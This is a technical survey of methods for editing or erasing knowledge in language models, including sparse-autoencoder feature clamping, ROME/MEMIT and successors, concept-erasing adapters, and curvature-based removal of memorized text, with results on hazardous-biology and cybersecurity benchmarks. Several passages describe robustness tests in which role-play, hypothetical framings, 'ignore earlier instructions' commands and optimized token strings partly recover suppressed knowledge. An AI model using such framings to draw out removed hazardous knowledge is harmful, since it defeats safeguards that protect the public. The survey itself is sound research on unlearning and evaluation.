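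## Editing features from a learned dictionary

Each feature in a learned dictionary is meant to stand for one concept. If it does, an editor can choose targets by meaning, rather than editing a neuron or attention head that may have several functions. When the dictionary contains a clean feature for the target, feature-based edits have removed concepts with less damage to similar topics than several rival methods caused. But several experiments suggest that these edits change a model's output more than the knowledge stored in it.

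### How an SAE encodes an activation

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a row of weights eᵢ and a constant bᵢ for each feature. Given a residual stream vector x, it computes eᵢ · x + bᵢ. The feature's value fᵢ is this result if it is above a cutoff, and zero otherwise. In Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, each feature has its own learned cutoff. Other SAEs keep only the k largest values. The decoder then uses these values to compute x̂, an approximation of x.

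The approximation x̂ never exactly matches x. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that changing the features cannot affect the difference between the two, so any target knowledge in that difference will remain even if the editor deletes every relevant feature.

The error also matters for how an editor applies a change. Replacing x with an edited x̂ adds the SAE's error to the stream along with the intended edit. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, found that this replacement worsened performance before they had removed any features. They therefore subtract the feature's contribution from the original vector, leaving everything else in place:

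x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

### Choosing features by when they fire

Most methods choose features by comparing how often they fire on the forget set and on the retain set. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, did it this way:

1. Run the model and the SAE on both sets, and record the share of tokens on which each feature fires.
2. Discard any feature that fires too often on the retain set, for example on more than 1% of its tokens.
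3. Rank the rest by how often they fire on the forget set and take the top few.

Their retain set was Wikipedia text, which contains relatively little biology, so features for ordinary biology could pass the second step. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) used harmless biology texts instead and lowered the limit to 0.01%. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) also compares how strongly the features fire.

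A feature, like a neuron, can fire on a text without affecting the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both fire on the word "green" and promote similar tokens. When the researchers asked a model for the color of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second left it unchanged. The second feature concerns the codes that represent green in software. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature made the model give the code for blue.

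The researchers then assembled ten groups of similar-looking features in which only one feature per group affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the texts on which each feature fired most strongly. Adding a list of the later features that each one influences improved the score to 0.381. The researchers chose these groups to be confusing, so ordinary candidates may be easier to tell apart, but an editor should still test each candidate by suppressing it on sample questions before including it in an edit.

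### Clamping a feature to a negative value

Farrell and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology from two small Gemma models without changing their weights. When a chosen feature fired, they clamped its value to a negative constant −c:

x′ = x − (fᵢ + c)dᵢ

If the feature's value was 10 and c was 20, the edit moved the stream 30 units against the feature's direction. When the feature didn't fire, the method left the stream unchanged.

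The older model, gemma-2b-it, answered 44.0% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers used only the 172 questions that it got right in all 24 orders of the four options. One question is about what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The answer involves selective pressure, and a feature for evolution and natural selection activated on it.

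With that feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. Clamping it to −5 changed little, but at about −20 the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 99%. Scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall until the clamp went below −30. The edited model was wrong in 19 of the 24 orders, about as often as if it had guessed. But a model that lacked the knowledge would be unsure, and this one was almost certain of a wrong answer. SAE features can't normally take negative values, so the clamp probably pushed the model into an unusual state instead of removing the knowledge.

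The researchers also clamped groups of features in the newer gemma-2-2b-it and compared the results with RMU's. For a similar drop on WMDP-Bio, clamping harmed answers about history, geography, computer science and aging more than RMU did, but harmed the model's predictions of ordinary web text less. The researchers concluded that either the SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve a lot.

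Another experiment tested whether the features' directions mattered. It used the same features to decide when to intervene, but pushed the residual stream along the directions of randomly chosen features. On gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage. On gemma-2b-it, however, random directions worked as well as the original ones. In that model, the features may have served only to detect biology questions, after which almost any large push would have ruined the answer.

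A strong push can also damage much more than the target. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) pushed gemma-2-2b-it against a single cybersecurity feature. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP-Cyber fell from 37.6% to 29.9%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 56.8% to 35.8% and accuracy on grade-school math fell from 43.8% to zero. Their formula applies the push whether or not the feature fires, which may explain much of the damage.

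### Clamping under stricter conditions

Khoriaty and colleagues tried to limit side effects by intervening less often. They noticed that few features are exactly zero, so intervening at any positive value would happen too often. Their Clamp Prime method raises the threshold slightly and clamps five features to −300. Refusal Clamp checks ten biology features. When any of them passes the threshold, it sets a different feature to −500, one that an automatic labeling tool had associated with refusal. They tested both methods on the base version of Gemma-2-2B and measured side effects on a selection of MMLU subjects.

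| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy, selected subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Clamping removed slightly more of the targeted knowledge than RMU but reduced performance more in other subjects. Refusal Clamp has the higher combined score, 0.823 to RMU's 0.807, but this small margin depends on weighting removal and retention equally.

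Refusal Clamp seems to work by disrupting the model whenever biology comes up, as random directions may have done in gemma-2b-it. When the researchers tried to extract an answer with an optimized string of tokens, the clamped model wrote gibberish. The clamp probably doesn't work by making the model refuse, since pushing the feature to a negative value should make refusals less likely if its label is right.

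*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also makes the edit conditional, using a classifier on the whole input to determine whether to clamp. Such conditions can reduce side effects, but Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the weights can still remove the hooks, the code that applies the clamp while the model runs.

### Training the weights to suppress features

Ashuach and colleagues designed CRISP to make the suppression permanent:

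1. Find the features whose firing counts on the target text most exceed those on the retain text, and keep those that also fire much more strongly there.
2. Fine-tune a low-rank addition to the weights so that these features have lower values on the target text.
3. During the same training, penalize changes to the residual stream on the retain text, and on 20 fluent sentences about the subject that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote.

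The finished model no longer needs the SAE. Training lowers the features' activations only on target text, so they can still activate on other text. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B after removing hazardous biology knowledge. A language model rated fluency from 0 to 2.

| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Ordinary biology questions | MMLU accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
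| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

On Gemma-2-2B, CRISP removed slightly less knowledge than RMU but was more specific. Scores on ordinary biology fell by less than one point with CRISP, compared with 6.5 points with RMU. The differences were smaller for cybersecurity. CRISP's better fluency may be partly due to training on the 20 sample sentences, since RMU has no equivalent training.

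Two of the features that CRISP selected in Gemma looked like mistakes because an online catalogue labeled one as a flower feature and the other as a financial crisis feature. But the researchers found that the flower feature also fired on text about viral replication, and the financial one on text about poisoning and terrorism. Either the labels were incomplete or the features mixed unrelated concepts. If the features were mixed, suppressing them could affect what the model knows about finance, and a retain set of biology texts would do little to prevent that.

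Wang and colleagues' method, SSPU, uses features to guide RMU. It draws RMU's random target vector from the directions of the features least active on the forget set, and penalizes weight changes outside the directions of the most active ones. On gemma-2-2b-it, SSPU lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy to 23.9%, compared with 27.1% for RMU, and the two methods had nearly the same MMLU score. Random guessing would score 25%, so at most about two points of the 3.2-point difference can be extra forgetting.

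SSPU's results on reworded questions are more persuasive. The researchers rewrote the questions as hypothetical scenarios, role-play, stories and commands to ignore earlier instructions. The model with the suppressed cybersecurity feature got 33% to 42% of these right, up from 29.9% on the original wording. The model edited with SSPU scored 25% or lower on all four kinds.

### Rewriting neurons along a feature's direction

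Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edit the feed-forward weights directly, without fine-tuning. Their method, PISCES, has four steps:

1. Multiply each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes or suppresses. Keep the features whose tokens mostly concern the target concept, and check them by hand.
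2. Run the SAE's encoder on every neuron's output vector as if it were an activation. This makes sense for an SAE trained on the outputs of feed-forward blocks, because those outputs are weighted sums of the neurons' output vectors.
3. Select the output vectors that contain a lot of a chosen feature, compared with the vector that contains the most.
4. In those vectors, set the feature's value to a negative number, rebuild the vector with the decoder, and write it back into the weights.

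Each rebuilt vector contains some reconstruction error, and the errors would add up if every vector were edited, so the third step selects only some vectors.

The researchers removed eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, one at a time from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept, leaving out any passages that answered the test questions. The table gives results as a percentage of the unedited model's score, with Gemma-2-2B first.

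| Method | Target accuracy | Similar topics | MMLU | Target accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU performed about equally before the relearning test, which reversed nearly all of RMU's effect and more than half of PISCES's. On Gemma, MEMIT's edits resisted relearning as well as PISCES's did, but MEMIT had also cut the model's MMLU score by over 40%, so the resistance may only reflect that the damaged model learned slowly.

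PISCES leaves the neurons' input weights alone, so fine-tuning can rebuild what it removed, just as it can restore a zeroed output vector.

Success depended on whether the dictionary had features that matched the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated whether each chosen feature did. Across the eleven concepts, better matches went with lower target accuracy after the edit (a correlation of −0.72). Golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland had features that matched well and gave the best results, while uranium did not and gave worse ones. Using more features tended to lower the MMLU score (a correlation of −0.64), so an editor can't make up for a poor match by adding features.

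Choosing features by the tokens they promote is also less reliable in early layers, as the researchers acknowledge. Guo and colleagues found that models retrieve facts in those layers. PISCES may therefore be better at finding features that express a concept than features that retrieve it.

Once the SAE is trained, the edit takes little computation. Editing one concept in Gemma took less than a fifth of the computation RMU needed, and further concepts added almost none.

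### Dictionaries for narrow targets

Broad subjects like golf often have their own features, but a private person may have none. Zehavi and colleagues trace the problem to the way SAEs learn. In a simplified account, the reconstruction loss is

loss = E₁(1 − C₁) + E₂(1 − C₂) + …

where Eⱼ is the average squared length of concept j's part of the activation, and Cⱼ is the share of it that the SAE captures. Large components therefore matter most, whether or not anybody wants to edit them.

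In a Qwen model trained on TOFU's invented authors, the three main directions of background text had about 329 times as much squared length as the three main directions left in the forget set after removing the background. At that ratio, capturing another 1% of the background would reduce the loss over three times as much as capturing the whole target.

In their method, SCALPEL, the researchers reword the text about each author in many ways, keeping the names, dates and other facts. They then train a new SAE with the additional goal of giving similar feature values to texts about the same author and different values to the retain set. For each feature, they divide its average strength on the target author by its average strength on background text. This ratio averaged 1.9 for the best five features in an ordinary SAE and 24.5 for the best five in SCALPEL's.

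Subtracting SCALPEL's features gave a much better balance of forgetting and retention than subtracting an ordinary SAE's, and roughly matched RMU. But Zehavi and colleagues say that the weights still contain the knowledge. The method is also poorly suited to privacy requests, because a company would have to keep a detector trained on the information the person had asked it to delete.

### What one French feature controls

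In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026), researchers suppressed one French-specific feature in Gemma 3 to test what the model would lose. It largely stopped producing French, but it still understood French, and its MMLU performance didn't suffer. They conclude that editing features affects what the model says but not what it knows.

The suppressed feature seems to have controlled whether the model wrote in French. The model evidently kept the links from French words to their meanings, which it needs to read French. To write French, it needs links from meanings to French words, plus a mechanism that selects French as the output language. Blocking that mechanism would be enough to stop the writing, even if the vocabulary and grammar were intact. One could test this by measuring whether the edited model still gives correct French sentences a higher probability than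 ungrammatical ones.

A single feature is unlikely to hold all of a model's French. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found French features in many layers. Features in earlier layers responded to things like verb endings and common function words, and features in later layers responded to sentence structure and the flow of conversation. Removing French would mean finding and deleting features in all these layers, including any that French shares with Spanish or Italian.

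Language may be an unusually easy case for this kind of suppression. Every reply has to be in some language, so a model could plausibly have a separate control for that choice. Su and colleagues got a similar result by flipping five attention heads. Facts may have no such control. Farrell and colleagues' clamp did change answers to multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to recognize the right option.

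Still, PISCES has a similar bias, since it selects features by the words they promote. Suslik and colleagues, two of whom worked on PISCES, later wrote that it is meant to suppress the generation of a concept and that it does best on open-ended questions.

If a hazardous skill behaved like French, an edited model might lose the ability to write a dangerous protocol but still understand one. A user could then write a draft and ask the model to find the mistakes. Testing only whether the model can write the protocol would not reveal this.

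### Are the features really parts of the model?

What a feature covers depends partly on the size of the dictionary. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) used SAEs with about 9,000 to 74,000 features on Gemma 2 2B and report that larger dictionaries divide features more finely. Deleting "the Texas feature" from a small dictionary may therefore remove more than deleting a feature with the same label from a large one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE's functional behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

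Sometimes no single feature matches the concept. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on invented biographies and looked for features that represented relations such as a person's city of birth. In an ordinary SAE, no feature was more informative about a relation than the next best feature. They then reserved one feature for each of six relations and trained it on labeled questions to represent that relation. Swapping one of these features for another produced the intended change in 94.8% of cases. This gives the editor a usable target, but it requires listing the concepts beforehand, and the researchers have shown it only for GPT-2. They also caution that the division into separate features comes from their training and may not reflect how the model is organized.

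Interpretable features may not even show that a model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then measured how well the description predicted where the feature fired. In many settings, especially with larger models, scores were similar for random and trained networks.

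The features themselves differed between random and trained networks. Those in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens and didn't become more complex in later layers, as features in trained models did. Heap and colleagues accept that some features in trained models reflect real computation, but their results mean that an editor can't use a high interpretability score as evidence that the model relies on a feature. Deleting the feature and measuring the effect is a better test.

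### Features compared with neurons

Chen and colleagues ran that deletion test on features and neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, selecting the units that were most active on each of a set of simple facts. In the 2B model, deleting the selected residual-stream features cut the right answer's probability by about 85%, compared with 45% for neurons. Deleting only the most active feature cut it by about 60%, roughly three times as much as deleting the most active neuron. Descriptions also predicted the activations of features better than those of neurons, although Heap and colleagues' results make that difference hard to interpret.

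The deletion result seems to conflict with Farrell and colleagues' finding that setting a feature to zero does nothing. One possible reason is that their feature covered evolution in general, while Chen and colleagues chose features for each specific fact. Another is that Chen and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error may have caused part of the drop.

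They then tested a permanent edit called FeatureErase. They taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and tried to remove them. The method decodes each relevant feature to see which neurons it involves most, then zeroes output weights belonging to those neurons. The comparison method zeroed the output vectors of neurons chosen directly. These are the approximate results:

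| Measure | FeatureErase | Neuron edit |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions it no longer answered | 80% | 65% |
| The same questions, reworded | 70% | 25% |
| Unrelated questions it still answered correctly | 70% | 20% |

The large difference on reworded questions suggests that features helped to find weights that matter beyond one wording. But the neuron edit is a weak baseline, because it left only about 20% of unrelated answers correct. The researchers chose its neurons with an earlier localization method, and a better method might have narrowed the gap.

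It is also unclear how much the two edits differ in what they change. Chen and colleagues say that FeatureErase zeroes individual weights, but in their final equation it zeroes whole columns of the output matrix, each of which is one neuron's output vector. If the equation is right, both methods delete neurons, and the experiment shows that a dictionary can be a good way to choose them.

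## Editing low-rank directions in the weights

A low-rank edit lets the editor choose which inputs trigger a change and how the output changes, so the editor can use a formula to rewrite a single fact. The formula relies on a sample of ordinary text to preserve the model's other knowledge, so it protects that knowledge only as well as the sample represents it. There is little evidence that such edits permanently delete anything.

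### Rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, derived the formula behind ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treat a feed-forward block's output matrix W as a lookup table. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value Wk is what the block adds to the residual stream there. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor keeps the key and changes the value:

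1. Find the key. The model reads the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts, and the editor averages the neuron activations at the last token of the name.
2. Find the new value v. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's real output. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
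3. Change W so that k now produces v.

Many matrices would satisfy the third step, and ROME uses the one that disturbs other keys least. Let D be the change to W, and let e = v − Wk be the correction that k needs, so that Dk must equal e. The disturbance is the average squared length of Dk′ over the keys k′ of ordinary text. It depends on those keys only through their second-moment matrix C, the average of k′k′ᵀ, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia. Minimizing the disturbance while holding Dk equal to e (with Lagrange multipliers) gives the condition

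DC = qkᵀ

for some column vector q. Multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives D = q(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, and the requirement Dk = e then fixes q. The edited matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The column v − Wk is the correction itself. The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines how strongly any key triggers it, and C⁻¹ shrinks that row along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The denominator scales the row so that k triggers exactly one full correction. Another key k′ triggers the fraction

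s = kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k.

Suppose a block has two neurons whose activations are uncorrelated, with average squares of 9 and 1, and the subject activates both equally, so k = (1, 1). A key of (1, 0) then triggers 10% of the correction and a key of (0, 1) triggers 90%, so the edit relies mostly on the neuron that is less active on ordinary text. The average disturbance is 0.9 times the squared length of e. Without C, each neuron would trigger half the correction, and the average disturbance would be 2.5 times the squared length of e.

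The fraction s also shows which other facts the edit may change. A subject whose key resembles k gets much of the same correction. Other facts about the same subject get all of it, because the key comes from the subject's last token and the model computes it before processing the rest of the prompt. The formula for W′ doesn't protect the Space Needle's height or architect. The model keeps those facts only if the search for v happens to preserve them, with some help from the penalty in the second step. This may partly explain why ROME did so poorly on Cohen and colleagues' tests of related facts.

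Meng, Bau and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false facts from CounterFact into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. An edit counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. For neighbouring subjects, the old answer was still correct and had to remain more probable than the new one.

| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
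| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. After an edit that made Pierre Curie a medical researcher, GPT-2 XL's output credited him with inventing the first vaccine but still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before. The researchers acknowledge that an edited model generates plausible but made-up details to go with the new fact, such as the vaccine. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output when it is asked for Seattle's famous landmark, which would need a separate edit.

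### Thousands of facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the formula to many facts. Their method, MEMIT, puts the new keys side by side in a matrix K and the corrections they need in a matrix E. The change to one layer is

D = EKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

The number λ, typically about 15,000, sets the weight of old keys relative to new ones. For a single edit, the formula reduces to ROME's with one extra term in the denominator, so the new key gets less than the full correction. The rank of D can be as high as the number of edits. With 10,000 edits, MEMIT can change every direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream, and the edit is no longer low-rank.

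MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers identified by causal tracing, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, the method finds the stream vector at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the needed change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Editing a layer changes the inputs to later layers, so the method recomputes the activations before editing the next one.

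After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with real facts, the model correctly answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their rewordings. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 ROME edits applied one after another, the model correctly answered only 21.0% of the edited questions and 0.9% of the unrelated ones.

### Many edits in a row

Deletion requests and corrections arrive over time, so a developer can't always make all the edits in one batch. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-J repeatedly in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* and found that it forgot in two phases. At first, each edit slightly damaged the model's recall of other facts, including those from earlier edits. Then the model suddenly lost both its old knowledge and its ability to take new edits. ROME's edits always succeeded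 until that point. MEMIT's sometimes failed, but its gradual phase lasted much longer and a single bad edit was less likely to ruin the model.

Even single edits work less well than the older tests suggest. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods for correcting Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers to questions. Such methods had succeeded about 96% of the time in published tests. When the edited model had to answer as it would in normal use, they succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, with ROME at 58.5% and MEMIT at 55.2%.

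Much of the gap came from two habits in earlier testing. Testers fed the model the correct answer one token at a time while it was answering, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. They also cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. On Llama-3-8B, letting the model stop by itself lowered ROME's success from 95.4% to 47.8%. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen and then kept repeating his name. In a test of removal, cutting the output short could hide that a model avoids the deleted fact at first but states it a sentence later.

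After 1,000 edits in a row, ROME's success rate was 0.1% on all three models tested and MEMIT's was at most 0.2%. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell below 3% with both. The original ROME code computed keys inconsistently, but these tests used a corrected version, so that bug can't explain the collapse. One form of fine-tuning kept 40.5% of its edits, but it too destroyed most unrelated knowledge. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, though no method reached 30% in the tests that varied the batch size.

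### Editing in directions that other text doesn't use

AlphaEdit tries to prevent this damage by restricting which keys can trigger a correction. It requires the change to W to have the form D = QP, where P is a projection matrix that removes from a key every direction that ordinary text uses. For an ordinary key k′, Pk′ is zero, so Dk′ is also zero and the output stays the same. The directions that P keeps make up the null space of the ordinary keys.

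In practice that null space is empty, because ordinary keys normally vary at least slightly in every direction (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026, *BetaEdit*). AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as part of the null space if the variation is below a threshold, such as 0.02. Each edit then changes the outputs for ordinary text a little, and the changes add up. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit often disturbed those outputs more than MEMIT did, although MEMIT does not guarantee that they stay the same.

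Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that turning off the projection barely affected the results in most of the settings they tried. In the layer they examined in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen directions exceeded the threshold, so P left nearly every edit unchanged. The results depended instead on a term in AlphaEdit's formula that penalizes large changes to the weights. When they lowered the threshold so that P removed more directions, the model retained more unrelated facts, but edits failed more often.

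The two-neuron block above shows why this trade-off arises. With a projection that protects the heavily used neuron, a key of (1, 0) triggers none of the correction and a key of (0, 1) triggers all of it. ROME's formula already gives the minimum average disturbance, so the projection raises it, from 0.9 to 1.0 times the squared length of e. The projection also makes it impossible to edit a subject whose key is (1, 0).

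BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty for disturbing ordinary keys and adds the keys of past edits to the protected set, recomputing P about every 1,000 edits. The table shows the share of new CounterFact answers that Llama 3 8B gave after edits made one at a time. All three methods also penalized changes to earlier edits.

| Edits so far | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.8% |
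| 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |

The collapse depends on the model as well as the method. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit still had 82.6% success after 10,000 edits. MMLU scores understate the damage from BetaEdit. On Llama 3 8B, its MMLU score was 59.0% after 5,000 edits and 57.4% after 10,000, but by then accuracy on unrelated CounterFact facts had fallen to 10.2%, from 21.8% before editing.

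BetaEdit's main weakness for concept removal is that it depends on each edit having a different subject. Liu and colleagues say it struggles with several edits to one subject, and erasing everything a model knows about Harry Potter would take many edits that set conflicting values for the same key.

Other work from 2026 changes what the editor protects. FisherEdit drops the projection and instead penalizes changes to any weight to which the model's predictions are sensitive, as measured by the average squared gradient on 1,000 MMLU questions. On CounterFact, its average score for editing success, rewordings and unrelated facts was 1 to 2 points above AlphaEdit's on each of three recent models. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) proposes decomposing the current weight matrix before each edit and preserving the strongest 10% of its components.

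### Removing one direction from every output

ROME changes what happens for one key. Directional ablation instead takes one direction d, of length one, out of the output for every key:

W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W.

This method suits a concept with its own direction better than a single fact. The formula contains no C, so it doesn't protect concepts whose directions overlap with d. The editor also has to change every matrix that might write d, since one unedited layer can add d back to the residual stream.

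The difficulty is finding d. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, find candidates with semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF). They record a block's neuron activations on many tokens and arrange them in a matrix A, with one column per token. They then look for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a group of neurons that tend to fire together, and the method keeps only its largest entries. Each column of Y lists how much of each group is present at one token. These amounts can't be negative, so the groups can only be added, not subtracted, which tends to separate the activations into recognizable parts. Entries of Z can be negative because neuron activations can be. Multiplying a column z by the block's output matrix W gives Wz, the direction the group writes to the stream. This direction can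 serve as d once it is scaled to length one.

SNMF builds each direction from particular neurons' output vectors, whereas an SAE trained on the residual stream learns its directions separately from the model's weights. SNMF also needs far fewer features. Shafran and colleagues used 100 to 400 per layer, and more than three quarters of them responded more to sentences about the concept in their description than to neutral sentences. The features also steered the model's writing toward their concepts better than large public SAEs did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that systematic comparisons at large scale are still limited.

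The neuron groups overlap. Shafran and colleagues found that the features for the days of the week share a core set of neurons, while each day also has neurons of its own that promote it or suppress the others. The direction for Monday therefore includes what the shared neurons write, and ablating it would probably damage the model's knowledge of the other six days. Building d from Monday's own neurons alone might do less harm, but it would leave part of the Monday feature in place.

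Suslik and colleagues used SNMF and directional ablation to erase whole concepts from feed-forward weights across several layers. On its own, this method lowered Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on the target concepts from 84.4% to 43.8%, still well above chance.

### Low-rank adapters trained to erase a concept

An editor can also let training choose the directions. A low-rank adapter replaces W with W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, and training changes only B and A. For a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix and r = 8, the editor trains about 164,000 numbers instead of 67 million. The editor can then add BA to W permanently. Publishing the adapter as a separate file instead would let anyone restore the original knowledge by not loading it.

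ELM, the method that Gandikota and colleagues designed to make a model write like a novice, trains adapters of this kind. For each next token, it computes a target probability from the original model:

target ∝ p(token) × (p(token, after a novice prompt) / p(token, after an expert prompt))^η

The prompts are short introductions such as "This text is written by a novice", and η sets the strength. Suppose the original model gives a technical term and a vague phrase a probability of 0.3 each. The expert prompt changes these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.2, and the novice prompt changes them to 0.1 and 0.4. With η = 1, the technical term's weight becomes 0.06 and the vague phrase's becomes 0.6, so the vague phrase is ten times as likely as the technical term. Training pushes the adapted model toward these targets on the forget set and toward the original model's predictions on the retain set.

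Gandikota and colleagues found that adapters in early layers worked best and damaged unrelated knowledge less than ordinary fine-tuning. The method also works on larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, it lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 33.1% on WMDP-Bio, and from 80.8% to 78.4% on MMLU.

The retain set serves the same purpose as C in ROME and has the same weakness, because nothing in training protects what the set leaves out. The training target is also a model's imitation of a novice, not the output of a model that never saw the material. To imitate a novice convincingly, a model may still need to recognize what an expert would say. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' relearning test undid most of ELM's effect, which is consistent with this possibility.

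### Directions that separate memorized text from skills

ROME, SNMF and adapters all start from text about a chosen target. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead look for directions in the weights that hold memorized material in general, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Curvature measures how sharply the model's loss rises as the weights move along a direction. For one memorized passage, the loss rises steeply along a few directions, but these differ between passages, so their curvature nearly vanishes when averaged over many texts. Skills that many texts need use the same directions each time, so the average curvature along those directions stays high. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorized text before it removes those skills.

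The researchers estimate curvature from two matrices, collected over about 20 million tokens. One is the second-moment matrix of the inputs to W, as in ROME. The other is the second-moment matrix of the gradients at its outputs. Each has a set of perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors) and a number for how much the data vary along each (its eigenvalue). Pairing an output direction uᵢ with an input direction vⱼ splits W into rank-one pieces:

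W = sum over i and j of (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ

The estimated curvature of a piece is the product of its two eigenvalues. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues kept the most curved pieces, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. Each deleted piece has rank one, but there are so many that the edit as a whole is not low-rank.

The curvature edit reduced the share of memorized training passages that the model recited exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. A rival method, trained to suppress memorized passages, reduced it to 6.0%. But the rival method left 60.0% of a set of famous quotations it hadn't trained on, compared with 16.1% for the curvature edit. Curvature may not be essential, because deleting the weakest components of the weight matrices left 17.5% of the quotations and did slightly less harm to the model's predictions of ordinary text. Curvature had a clearer advantage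 in the 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7% of the quotations and deleting the weakest components left 39.6%.

The edit also removed more than recitation:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

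In one word problem, the edited model worked out every earlier step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit did the most damage to recall of rare facts. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. A developer worried about verbatim copying may accept these losses, but the method can't remove one person's address without also removing whatever else the model rarely uses.

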